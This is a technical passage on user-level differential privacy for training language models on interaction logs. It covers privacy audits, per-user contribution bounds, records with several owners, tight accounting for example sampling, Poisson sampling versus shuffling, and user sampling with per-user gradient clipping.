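By the AUROC formula, the attack on the unprotected Enron model implies a user-level epsilon of at least about 2. The true value could be higher, because ordinary training provides no privacy guarantee, and a stronger attack or a more distinctive user could show more leakage. The AUROC of 64.7% under example-level privacy implies a user-level epsilon of at least 0.6, with no useful upper limit for users who sent hundreds of emails.

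Researchers call a deliberate search for such a lower limit an audit, as *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) defines it. To allow for chance, an auditor replaces the observed true positive rate with a pessimistically low estimate and the false positive rate with a high one. With these adjustments, a small sample provides little evidence. If an attack raises no false alarms among 68 non-participants, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 4.3%, at 95% confidence. If the same attack catches six of 68 participants, the lower limit is zero.

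In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) audited a user-level privacy guarantee for Private Evolution, a method that produces synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server sends every user the same list of candidate texts, users vote for those closest to their own, and the server sees only noisy totals. The auditors replaced about 1% of the candidates with probes designed to attract the votes of one known user, then tested whether the totals revealed that user's presence.

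The proof gave an epsilon of 1.695 for one round of voting. With an unaltered list, the audit found a lower limit of about 0.25 on both datasets, Yelp reviews and tweets. The best probes based on real users' writing raised it to 0.56 and 0.68, while artificial users whose records were random strings gave about 1.1. Real users' data therefore seems to leak less than the worst case in this system, at least to these attacks. The random strings came much closer to the proven limit, so a loose proof cannot be the main reason for the gap with real text.

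An audit can also show that a guarantee is false. If its lower limit on epsilon is above the claimed value, either the proof is wrong or the software does not do what the proof assumes. For instance, the software may shuffle records where the calculation assumed random sampling. But, as *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) emphasises, an audit that finds no violation does not certify privacy.

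Close audits also require a lot of computation. Aketi and colleagues ran a million trials with the user present and a million without, which was feasible because each trial was only a noisy vote count. Fine-tuning a language model that many times would be impractical, so they point to methods that plant many test cases in a single run.

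## Limiting how much each user contributes

In the user inference experiments, cutting each user's documents from 100 to five was the most effective defence without noise. Differential privacy also needs such a limit. Group privacy turns a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for k records, so a trainer who samples single records but wants to protect whole users must know the largest number of records any user can have. In a raw log, that is the heaviest user's record count, which can be very large. The trainer therefore chooses a contribution bound and drops records until no user exceeds it.

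### What the bound trades

Suppose 100 people use a small search engine. Fifty of them have two queries each in the log, 40 have ten each, nine have 50 each, and one, a lawyer, has 1,050, for a total of 2,000. All of the lawyer's queries are about law, as are a tenth of everyone else's. The company wants to publish the share of all queries that are about law, with a user-level epsilon of 1.

With a contribution bound of k, adding or removing one person changes the count of law queries by at most k. The company can hide that change by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale k/epsilon, which gives the chosen epsilon with a delta of zero. At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4k. The company then divides the noisy count by the number of records it kept, which this example treats as public.

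| Bound k | Records kept | Lawyer's share of them | Share about law, before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1% | 10.9% | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 600 | 1.7% | 11.5% | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 14.5% | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 1,150 | 17% | 25.7% | 25 points |
| 1,050 | 2,000 | 52.5% | 57% | 74 points |

At a bound of two, the noise is small, but the company discards 90% of its log and estimates the share at about 11%, when the true share is 57%. At a bound of 1,050, the company keeps the whole log, but the noise is larger than the true share.

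No bound in the table gives a usable estimate of the 57% share. No other method with this guarantee could do so reliably, because the share would be 10% without the lawyer, and a user-level guarantee is meant to hide the effect of any one person's data. But a low bound gives nearly the right answer if the company wants to know what its typical user searches for.

Discarding records introduces bias, and adding noise introduces variance. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues examined this trade-off in a 2019 paper on bounding user contributions. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024), which cites their work, warns that a strict cap removes what may be the most interesting data and describes the trade-off as still a problem in practice.

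For a simple total, such as the number of queries in the log, raising the bound from k to k + 1 recovers one record from every user who has more than k, but adds 1/ε to the average size of the noise. The best bound therefore leaves about 1/ε users above it. At an epsilon of 0.1, it removes records from only about the ten heaviest users. Training a language model adds noise to every weight's gradient instead of to one number, so noise matters more and a good bound may remove records from many more users.

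### Publishing search queries

Three years after AOL released its search logs, *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2009) showed how a search company could publish its common queries with a user-level guarantee. The procedure first keeps only the first d queries and a fixed number of clicks from each user, because otherwise one person could have unlimited influence over which queries appeared. It then counts how often each query occurs, adds Laplace noise with scale b to each count, and publishes the queries whose noisy counts exceed a threshold K.

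At ordinary settings, choosing which queries to publish costs

ε = d/b and δ = (d/2) · e^((d − K)/b)

Epsilon and delta both grow with d, the number of queries each user may contribute. To hold epsilon at 1 and delta at one in a million as d rises, the company has to raise the noise scale b and the publication threshold K. The threshold is about 14 for one query per user, about 164 for ten, and about 600 for 34, which Korolova and colleagues give as an average user's monthly total. Allowing more queries per user therefore removes more rare queries from the published list, including those of people who hardly use the service. Publishing the counts and clicks as well adds to epsilon.

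Keeping the first d queries is simple, but in a log sorted by date it keeps the oldest ones. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a PhD thesis that describes a system for private database queries, warns that this can bias the data. The system instead randomly selects up to a fixed number of records from each user. Sampling each record independently would not enforce the limit, because a heavy user could still exceed it by chance.

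### Which records to keep

Chua and colleagues tested whether a trainer can do better than a random choice. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The two datasets were the Enron emails and BookSum, a collection of book summaries in which each book counted as one user. BookSum has 9,600 training records, with a median of 28.5 per book.

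They compared five rules for choosing records, with k fixed at ten. In the rules, perplexity means how badly the model predicted a record before fine-tuning. The table gives the model's perplexity on held-out Enron emails after fine-tuning, with one column for each rule.

| Epsilon | Longest | Random | Highest perplexity | Lowest perplexity | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.95 | 35.23 | 35.28 | 35.28 | 35.24 |
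| 3 | 31.32 | 31.45 | 31.53 | 31.62 | 31.94 |
| 8 | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.40 | 28.58 | 28.70 |

Keeping the longest emails was best at every epsilon, but it beat random choice by 1% or less. Chua and colleagues suggest that longer emails are more informative. They also contain more text, and the bound limits the number of records per user, not the number of words. On BookSum, no rule won consistently, and at an epsilon of 1 all five results lay between 27.31 and 27.40. Random choice is therefore a reasonable default, though keeping the longest records may help slightly when their lengths vary a lot.

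All five rules depend only on a user's own records and a model trained on public text, which matters for the privacy guarantee. If a trainer instead kept the records that differed most from everyone else's, adding one person to the log could change which records the trainer kept from many other people, and the training set could change by far more than k records.

Chua and colleagues also varied k, this time choosing records at random. The rows without noise show how much the extra records help when training is not private.

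| Dataset and epsilon | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, ε = 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 | – |
| Enron, ε = 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 | – |
| Enron, ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 | – |
| Enron, no noise | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 | – |
| BookSum, ε = 1 | 27.30 | 27.34 | 27.31 | 27.54 |
| BookSum, ε = 3 | 27.13 | 27.15 | 27.15 | 27.22 |
| BookSum, ε = 8 | 27.08 | 27.05 | 27.00 | 27.07 |
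| BookSum, no noise | 26.07 | 25.75 | 25.62 | 25.53 |

On Enron, raising the limit from two records per sender to five cut perplexity by 14% without noise, but by only 4% at an epsilon of 1. Raising it again to ten lost about two-thirds of that 4% gain at an epsilon of 1, but at an epsilon of 8 ten records were still slightly better than five, so a higher limit can work when privacy is weaker. The same pattern was weaker on BookSum, where the researchers also tried 50 records per book. Perplexity with 50 was worse than with ten at all three epsilons, but better without noise.

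Chua and colleagues repeated emails from any sender who had fewer than k until there were k, which probably makes high bounds look worse than they need to. The median sender has two emails, so at k = 10 each email from at least half the senders appeared in the training set five or more times on average. Raising k gave these senders more copies but no new text. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have hurt the model.

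### The median rule

Charles and colleagues looked for a way to set k without a new search for every dataset. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on Stack Overflow and CC-News, varying k, epsilon and the amount of computation. A k of about 128 worked well on Stack Overflow and about 16 on CC-News, each very close to that dataset's median number of records per user. Similar values worked across the epsilons and amounts of computation they tried.

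Setting the limit at the median number of records per user lets half the users keep everything, but it still discards a large share of the data. A limit of 128 posts for each of Stack Overflow's 342,477 users leaves at most 43.8 million posts, or 32% of the dataset. For CC-News, at most 20% remains. That this much text can be discarded without harm suggests that a heavy user's later records add little to the earlier ones.

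However, Chua and colleagues' results do not fit the median rule. The Enron median is two, and two was the worst bound they tried at every epsilon, between 3% and 6% worse than the best. The BookSum median is 28.5, but bounds of five and ten were slightly better than 20 at every epsilon. Two records from each of about 18,000 senders is a very small training set, which may explain the Enron result. The median is a sensible place to start a search, but two datasets are weak evidence for using it without trying other bounds.

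The median also depends on private data, so the trainer must compute it privately. This uses little of the privacy budget, because each person contributes only their record count. The system in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* finds a median by binary search. For a range of 1 to 1,024, the search would start at 512, count the users below and above, and add noise to both counts. It would then move to the half with the larger noisy count and repeat the step at that half's midpoint. Ten steps narrow the range to a single value.

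If the trainer gives the whole search for the median an epsilon of 0.1, or 0.01 per step, each noisy count has an error of about 141 users. That is negligible among Stack Overflow's 342,477 users, but in a log with only a few hundred, it would be too large for the result to be useful. The epsilon used to find the median adds to the epsilon of the training.

*Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, instead uses the exponential mechanism to choose a new bound each day. The mechanism gives each candidate bound a score u and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(εu/2Δ), where Δ is the most that one person can change any score. To choose a bound near the median, a suitable score is lower the more the numbers of users above and below the candidate differ. Candidates near the true median are then by far the most likely to be chosen, but no single user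 can change the probabilities much.

The median contribution per user does not measure the error that a bound will cause. If a formula for that error exists, a trainer can choose the bound that minimizes it, but there is no such formula for language-model training. There is one for histograms, which count how many records fall into each category. When the number of categories is limited, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for choosing a bound whose error is at most twice that of the best possible bound.

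### Keeping every record

A cap on the number of records is a crude limit, and several methods restrict a heavy user's influence without discarding any records. For example, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) limits the size of each user's total contribution to summaries of complaints and reviews. Software assigns each record weights on a fixed list of topics, with each record's weights adding up to at most 1, then sums the weights for each user. If a user's total exceeds a bound B, the software scales down all of that user's weights by the same factor so that the total equals B.

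If a user has 60 complaints about delivery and 40 about billing, and B is 5, the 100 complaints are scaled down to count as three about delivery and two about billing. Adding or removing this user changes the overall totals by at most 5, just as it would with a cap of five records. Scaling preserves the proportions exactly, whereas a random choice of five complaints would miss billing altogether about 7% of the time. User sampling applies a similar idea to training by clipping each user's average gradient.

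A trainer can also limit both the number of records each user contributes and the size of each record. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the combination of these limits that gives the smallest worst-case error when estimating an average, without assuming that users have similar data. In simulations where all records came from one distribution, this combination also did much better than a well-known earlier strategy. Both results are for estimating an average of numbers, which is much simpler than training a model.

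A trainer can also give records fractional weights, whereas a cap gives each record a weight of one or zero. To make the lawyer count as ten queries, the trainer could keep all 1,050 and give each a weight of 10/1,050. Charles and colleagues mention theoretical work that chooses the weights to make the result as useful as possible, but they see no clear way to apply it to language models because it needs a mathematical bound on that usefulness.

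*User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning* (Kaiser, Eigenmann et al., 2025) divides each person's epsilon among that person's own records. Suppose the target is a user-level epsilon of 8 and each person can contribute at most 64 records. If every record gets the same epsilon, simple division, ignoring delta, gives each one 0.125. A patient with one X-ray then has a total epsilon of 0.125, far stricter than the target, and the model learns less from that image than the target would allow. With individual budgets, that image gets the full 8, a patient with four images gets 2 for each, and only a patient with 64 images gets 0.125 for each.

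They enforce these budgets in two ways. One method samples a heavy user's records at a lower rate. The other samples all records at the same rate but clips a heavy user's gradients to a smaller norm. Both methods set these rates or norms so that every user reaches the same total budget.

Kaiser and colleagues tested this at a user-level epsilon of 8 on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They raised the cap from one image per patient to 64 and trained an image classifier five times at each setting. The classifier got worse as the cap rose when budgets were equal, but with individual budgets its accuracy hardly changed and was comparable to that of a classifier with only a record-level guarantee. Results were similar whether they adjusted the sampling or the clipping.

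Text logs are a harder case because one user can contribute far more records. CheXpert's patients average 3.4 images and none has more than 92, while one Enron sender has 5,049 emails. Dividing an epsilon of 8 among that many emails leaves less than 0.002 for each. Kaiser and colleagues themselves suggest that a cap may still help when some users have ten times as many records as others, because without one the budget is split into very small shares.

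Their method also treats the number of records per user as public. That may be acceptable for X-rays, but a count can be sensitive in a log if it shows, for instance, that someone sent a crisis service hundreds of messages. They describe an alternative that keeps the counts private by tracking each person's privacy loss during training and removing that person's records once the privacy budget runs out. They did not pursue it because models tend to forget data that is removed partway through training.

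### Who counts as a user

Bounds, medians and individual budgets all require each record to have a label identifying its owner. In the database system described in *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, the label can be anything, such as a device, an organisation or a row number. Using row numbers gives an example-level guarantee. The calculation is the same for any label, but interpreting epsilon requires knowing what the label identifies.

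Many people search without signing in, so a search company might label records by device. Someone with a phone, a laptop and a work computer can then contribute up to k records from each, which weakens their protection, just as having several accounts would. The company could link the devices, but only by learning more about its users. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* points out this conflict with data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more personal data than necessary.

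Sharing a device has the opposite effect. If a family searches on one tablet, the guarantee covers all their searches together, so each member has at least the stated protection for what they typed there. The drawback is that the model learns from at most k of the family's searches instead of up to k from each person.

A trainer can choose a wider privacy unit, such as an employer, to hide facts that many colleagues mention. But wider units are fewer in number. If all the mail came from one company and that company were the unit, the model could learn almost nothing, because hiding the company's presence would mean hiding the whole dataset.

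The available data sometimes limits the choice of privacy unit. Chua and colleagues protected individual books in BookSum because the dataset does not name authors. An author with five books in the dataset therefore has a weaker guarantee for all five together than for any one of them.

### Records with several owners

An email may reveal something about its sender or any of its recipients. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If only the sender owns an email, Bob's user-level guarantee covers the emails he wrote about his operation but not those he received. Ganesh and colleagues therefore count the sender and all recipients as owners.

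Shared ownership makes it much harder to apply a contribution bound. When each record has one owner, the trainer can pick k records for each person separately. With several owners, a record that fits within Alice's limit may exceed Bob's. Take five emails among four people:

1. Alice and Bob
2. Alice, Bob and Carol
3. Bob and Dan
4. Bob and Carol
5. Carol and Dan

Bob is in four of the emails. If each user can appear in at most two, we can keep at most three emails, two of Bob's and the one between Carol and Dan.

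Ganesh and colleagues prove that finding the largest possible selection is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They instead use a greedy procedure that sorts the records by number of owners, fewest first, then goes through them in order and keeps each one unless one of its owners already has k kept records.

The greedy procedure was tested on abstracts of scientific papers, with each paper's authors treated as its owners. With a bound of two papers per author, it kept 370,019 papers, about a fifth of the total, while the largest possible selection had 374,663. With a bound of three, it kept 475,831 out of a possible 482,128. Compared with the largest selections, the greedy ones needed at most 1.25% more noise and raised the model's loss by at most 0.25%. The exact solver did not finish for larger bounds, so the comparison covers only very strict bounds.

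The makeup of a selection also matters, not just its size. The greedy procedure over-represents records with few owners because it starts with them. Ganesh and colleagues compared its selection with a random one of the same size, using the same noise and not enforcing the bound on the random set. The greedy selection produced a noticeably worse model, with a loss in quality about as large as dividing epsilon by 1.4 or more would cause. Papers with many authors were better training text. In an email log, the same procedure would favour messages between two people over group threads, and a model meant to help with group threads would probably perform worse.

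On the abstracts, letting the procedure add a paper again when its authors still had room under the bound lowered the loss at every epsilon and bound tested. In a synthetic task, repetition helped only at low values of epsilon, where noise was the main problem. Aiming for the largest possible set with repeats backfired, because the solver filled it with copies of single-author papers. At a bound of two, the set had 462,001 records but only 231,335 distinct ones.

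The greedy procedure handles one record at a time, which is too slow for very large logs. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that many computers can run in parallel. This version treats the data as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each user is a point, and each record is an edge that joins all its owners.

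The software uses one random ordering of the records for all users. In each round, for every user still below the bound, it selects that user's first remaining records, up to the number the user can still contribute. It keeps a record only if it selected that record for every user who owns it. When a user reaches the bound, the software drops that user's remaining records.

Suppose the order for the five emails is 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. In the first round, Alice proposes emails 1 and 2, Bob proposes 1 and 4, Carol proposes 4 and 2, and Dan proposes 3 and 5. Emails 1 and 4 stay because all their owners proposed them. Bob now has two emails, so emails 2 and 3 drop out. In the second round, Carol and Dan both propose email 5, which completes the largest possible selection.

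With a shared order, every round keeps at least one record as long as any remain, because the first eligible record is at the top of each owner's list. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many rounds a real log would need or how much text would be kept.

Shared records also complicate the definition of privacy. Suppose Alice had never used the service. Emails 1 and 2 would not exist, and the same procedure would keep emails 3, 4 and 5. Email 3, between Bob and Dan, would be in the training set only because Alice was absent. In a large log, one person's absence could cause a long chain of such changes, so a bound of k would not limit how much the training set differs.

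Ganesh and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Under their definition, fixed-graph differential privacy, both datasets have the same records with the same owners, and only the text of one person's records differs. The selection of records ignores the text, so it is the same for both datasets. The guarantee hides the content of every email that person sent or received, but does not formally hide that they were in the log or whom they wrote to. Ganesh and colleagues think a realistic attack exploiting this gap is quite unlikely, but leave the question open. Hiding a person's presence as well would need methods that the researchers consider too slow even for modest models.

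### People in other people's records

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object that text does not divide neatly into one person's data and another's. In one example, Alice texts her friends Bob and Charlie about her divorce. Deleting all her messages leaves Bob's replies, which repeat what she told them. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves a later one in which Bob and Charlie discuss the divorce without her. In another example, an Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to arrange insurance, though she did not work there and had no account in the log.

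An example-level guarantee hides one of these messages, and a user-level guarantee for Alice hides only what she wrote. Brown and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects information with clear borders, which most private facts in conversation do not have. They recommend training language models only on text that people wrote for the public, which would rule out interaction logs at any epsilon.

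The objection only partly holds, because the protection a fact receives depends on how many users' records contain it, whoever it concerns. If a wife's social security number occurs only in her husband's emails, removing his records removes the number entirely, so his user-level guarantee protects her number as well as his own. If Alice's divorce appears in her account, Bob's and Charlie's, group privacy applies to three users, and a user-level epsilon of 1 and delta of one in a million become an epsilon of 3 and a delta of about 11 in a million. By the same rule, the guarantee disappears at around 15 accounts. The objection is therefore strongest for facts that many users mention, such as a rumour about a pupil that half a school discusses.

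Ganesh and colleagues also count a message's recipients as its owners, so Alice's guarantee covers Bob's replies to her. It still does not cover the conversation between Bob and Charlie, because the email or chat software lists only participants, and she is not one of them.

A trainer could count everyone mentioned in a record as one of its owners. Ganesh and colleagues assume that the list of owners is readily available, but note that it can be hard to obtain in other settings, as with faces in photographs. In text, software would have to work out who "my wife" or "the new girl in accounts" is, which means identifying people who never used the service. The contribution bound would apply to them too, so with a bound of ten, at most ten training records could mention any one person, even a head of state.

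## Sampling records and accounting for whole users

Once no user has more than k records, a trainer can protect whole users with almost the same code that protects single records. The method is example sampling, which Charles and colleagues call DP-SGD-ELS and Chua, Huang and colleagues call Group Privacy.

1. **Limit contributions.** Before training, the trainer keeps at most k records from each user. This selection stays the same for the whole run, so the model never learns from the discarded records.
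2. **Set the noise.** An accountant finds the smallest noise multiplier σ that meets the target user-level epsilon and delta for this k.
3. **Train.** The trainer runs ordinary example-level DP-SGD on the remaining records. Each record enters a batch with probability p, whoever wrote it, and the computer clips its gradient separately.

Only the filter at the start and the value of σ are new. Charles and colleagues include the few lines of code that compute σ with Google's open-source dp_accounting library. Training is not much slower. With LoRA and a batch of 1,024 emails, Chua, Huang and colleagues measured 12.70 seconds per step on GPT-2 small, compared with 11.95 seconds without privacy. The extra time was about 4% for two larger GPT-2 models.

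### How many of a user's records enter a batch

Choosing σ is the difficult part. The generic group privacy rule uses only the epsilon and delta of the whole run, not how the trainer forms batches. In DP-SGD, a batch rarely contains many records from one user. If a user has k records and each is sampled with probability p, the number in a batch follows a binomial distribution. For a user with ten records and a p of 0.01, the average is 0.1 records per step.

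| Records from this user in one batch | Probability | Expected steps out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 1,809 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 183 |
| 2 | 0.42% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The generic rule can greatly overstate epsilon. To certify nine records at an epsilon of 50 and a delta of one in a million, the usual version needs a single-record delta of about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. The single-record epsilon must then be large enough to cover extremely unlucky runs, and the rule multiplies it by nine, as if all nine records could be that unlucky together. Deltas this small also cause rounding errors in the software.

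### The mixture-of-Gaussians accountant

A tight accountant works with the binomial count directly. Charles and colleagues prove that example sampling satisfies user-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for every ε of zero or more, with

δ(ε) = H( N(0, σ²)^⊗T , N(Binom(k, p), σ²)^⊗T )

The terms have the following meanings.

- **N(0, σ²)** is pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
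- **N(Binom(k, p), σ²)** is noise shifted by a random count. To draw from it, pick a number from the binomial distribution and add noise to it.
- **⊗T** means T independent draws, one for each training step.
- **H** measures how far two distributions P and Q violate a pure-epsilon guarantee. It is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε·Q(S) over all sets S of outcomes, with P and Q in whichever order gives the larger result.

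The second distribution is a weighted mixture of bell curves centred on the integers from 0 to k, hence the name mixture of Gaussians. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues introduced the tool in *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) and noted that it could handle groups of records. Ganesh gave the full analysis for groups of k records in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024). Charles and colleagues applied it to users by limiting each user to k records.

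The proof works one step at a time, with the other users' records in the batch held fixed. Those records contribute the same amount whether or not the user in question is in the data, so an observer who knows them can subtract their contribution. In units of C, the remainder is pure noise if the user is absent, and noise plus the sum of her sampled gradients if she is present. Each gradient has a length of at most 1, so the length of the sum is at most the number of her records in the batch. Replacing the length with that number can only make the two cases easier to tell apart, and it leaves the one-dimensional comparison in the theorem.

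Suppose k is 10, p is 0.01 and σ is 1, and the observer sees a value of 3 after the subtraction. That value is about 2.25 times as likely if the user is in the data as if she is not. A value of 0 is about 4% less likely if she is in the data. The accountant computes the distribution of the logarithm of this ratio for one step, combines it over T steps and derives epsilon and delta from the result.

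The formula can't be improved without further assumptions about the model. Charles and colleagues describe a one-weight model in which each of the user's records has a gradient of −1 and everyone else's have a gradient of 0. Each update then reveals exactly the number of the user's records in the batch, plus noise.

The theorem also assumes that the observer sees the model after every step, but a company usually releases only the final one. Ganesh conjectured that hiding the intermediate models would make little or no difference for general non-convex losses, the kind used to train neural networks. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a later result by Annamalai that hiding them does not improve the guarantee in general when the trainer samples records independently.

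### How much the tighter accountant saves

Charles and colleagues compared the two calculations over 2,000 steps, with a p of 0.01 and a delta of one in a million, for k up to ten. Epsilon grew almost linearly with k under the new accountant and exponentially under the generic rule. At noise multipliers of 0.5 and 1, the generic rule gave no finite epsilon once k was large enough. Ganesh used the same settings, which correspond to 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With σ at 1, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more. Ganesh uses nine times the single-record epsilon as a lower bound on the true value for nine records, and the new accountant's result was close to that bound.

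These comparisons hold the noise fixed and compare epsilon. A trainer usually chooses epsilon first and wants to know how much less noise will meet it. Ganesh and Charles write that earlier work added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary, but the possible reduction depends heavily on the target epsilon. Ganesh found that the gap between the earlier and correct epsilon values widens as noise falls, so it is largest where epsilon is already in the tens and even the correct value guarantees very little privacy.

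The tight accountant reduces the required noise much less at a stricter privacy target. For a user-level epsilon of 8 and ten records per user, with the same steps, sampling rate and delta, a normal approximation gives a σ of about 3.0 under the tight accountant. The generic rule gives 3.2 to 3.4, depending on which version of its delta formula the trainer uses. The extra noise, roughly a tenth, is worth avoiding but would not by itself make example sampling impractical. The generic rule is still needed for private algorithms other than DP-SGD that have no tight accountant.

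Raising k does not always require more noise. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise for 1,024 users with 32 records each and an average batch size of 64. If the trainer keeps one record per user (k = 1), p is 1/16. If the trainer keeps 16 (k = 16), the training set is 16 times as large and p falls to 1/256. In both cases, a batch contains an average of 1/16 of a record from each user, and k had almost no effect on the noise.

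If a log has a few heavy users but most people have only two records, raising k from two to 16 adds little to the training set, so p hardly falls. A heavy user's expected number of records per batch then rises almost eightfold, and σ has to rise to compensate.

### Why shuffling can weaken the guarantee

The binomial count is correct only if the trainer draws each record independently at every step, a procedure called Poisson sampling. Shuffling instead produces batches of equal size. Chua, Huang and colleagues, like Charles and colleagues, shuffled the data but calculated σ as if they had used Poisson sampling.

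Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* how much the choice between Poisson sampling and shuffling can affect epsilon. They considered one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with a delta of one in a million. At a σ of 0.5, epsilon was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.994 with shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gave about 10.997, so shuffling provided almost no extra privacy. At a σ of 1.3, epsilon was below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

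When all batches are the same size, other people's records can reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose each batch has 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1 to the sum. A batch without the target adds up to −100. The target's batch adds up to −98 if the target contributes 1, or −99 if a blank replaces it. With little noise, an observer can identify that batch in either case and then focus on it. Under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary by about ten records either way, so an unusual total is poor evidence of where the target is.

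The guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though a language model's gradients will not look like it. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) states that audits have found a gap of up to a factor of four between deployed samplers and reported guarantees.

Both groups that fine-tuned language models compared methods under this shortcut, which is reasonable when the differences are large. Small differences are less reliable because the gap depends on σ and the number of steps, which can differ between methods.

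### Sampling that matches the proof

The simplest remedy is to use Poisson sampling, and the obstacles are mostly technical. Picking random records from a dataset too large for memory is slow, and some hardware, including Google's TPUs, requires every batch to be the same size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues solved the first problem by preparing the batches on many machines in parallel. For the second, they set a maximum batch size, filled smaller batches with blank records and randomly dropped records from larger ones.

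They then compared models trained with Poisson sampling and with shuffling. At the same σ, the models performed about equally well, so the correct method, Poisson sampling, barely reduces model quality. When they instead set σ to meet the same privacy target, shuffling did worse at small epsilons, even with an optimistic estimate of its privacy.

Dropping records from an overfull batch complicates the proof, because adding one record to a full batch can push out another and change the sum by two gradients instead of one. Ganesh's *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) weights this doubled change by the probability that a batch overflows.

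Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, avoid the doubling by adding a random number of blank records before they truncate the batch. If a real record is removed, a blank can take its place, so the sum changes by only one gradient. The blanks also hide the true batch size from a server that can count incoming messages. In their tests, this masking raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, provided the distribution for the number of blanks was well chosen. For an average batch of 1,024, that is about 32 blanks. According to the paper, recent large-scale private training of language models has used Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size.

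Random allocation is closer to shuffling. Each record joins a fixed number of steps, chosen at random and independently of the other records, so every record is used equally often and batch sizes vary only a little. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024) found that models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling, and that their privacy was similar to that of Poisson sampling in practical settings. But its privacy figures came from simulations and held only with high probability.

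Later work supplied the missing calculations. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that, for the same noise and average batch size, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings. Trainers still need a privacy accountant built for random allocation. Che and Xu prove that using Poisson formulas in accounting that tracks the whole privacy loss distribution can produce a false guarantee. They also describe tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem. Shuffling is still the usual practice, according to *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026).

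Most of this work protects one record, but a trainer who samples examples has to protect up to k records from the same user. Ganesh extended the group analysis to fixed-size batches, but the result holds only if the trainer draws a fresh random batch at every step rather than shuffling the data. In a fixed-size batch, each of the user's records displaces someone else's, so the possible change doubles and the trainer needs about twice the noise multiplier.

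A trainer who wants to use the binomial theorem can keep Poisson sampling and set the maximum batch size high enough that overflow almost never happens. With an average batch of 1,024 and a maximum of 1,280, the chance of any overflow in 2,000 steps is below one in ten billion, which a slight increase in delta can cover. About a fifth of each batch is then padding.

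## Sampling users and clipping each user's average gradient

Example sampling treats every record separately and needs extra noise in case several of one user's records land in the same batch. User sampling draws users instead, averages the gradients from each user's records, and clips the result, which limits that user's total influence on the update. Charles and colleagues call the method DP-SGD-ULS, and Chua and colleagues call it User-wise DP-SGD.

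1. The trainer includes each of the N users with probability q, which gives a cohort of M = qN users on average.
2. For each user in the cohort, the trainer picks up to G of that user's records at random.
3. The computer works out a gradient for each record and averages the gradients within each user.
4. It clips each user's average to length C.
5. It adds up the clipped averages and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
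6. It divides the result by M and updates the weights.

Suppose C is 1 and Alice has four records in the batch, each with a gradient of length 4. If the gradients all point the same way, their average has length 4. If they are all perpendicular to each other, it has length 2. Either way, clipping shortens the average to 1. Example sampling would clip each gradient to length 1 separately, so four aligned gradients would add up to length 4.

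The trainer picks a new sample of records each time it draws a user, so no record is permanently excluded. The most prolific Enron sender has 5,049 emails. If the trainer drew 1,024 of the roughly 18,000 senders at each of 2,000 steps and used ten emails from each, it would draw this sender in about 114 steps and train on about 1,000 different emails of theirs. Example sampling with a contribution bound of ten would use the same ten emails throughout.

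User sampling also changes how much each user's text influences the model. In the earlier example of a small search engine, one of the hundred users, a lawyer, wrote more than half of the queries. Ordinary training weights every record equally, but user sampling is as likely to draw her as someone with two queries, and clipping limits both users' average gradients to the same maximum norm. The model therefore learns to predict the typical user's text.

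### Why the ordinary accountant applies

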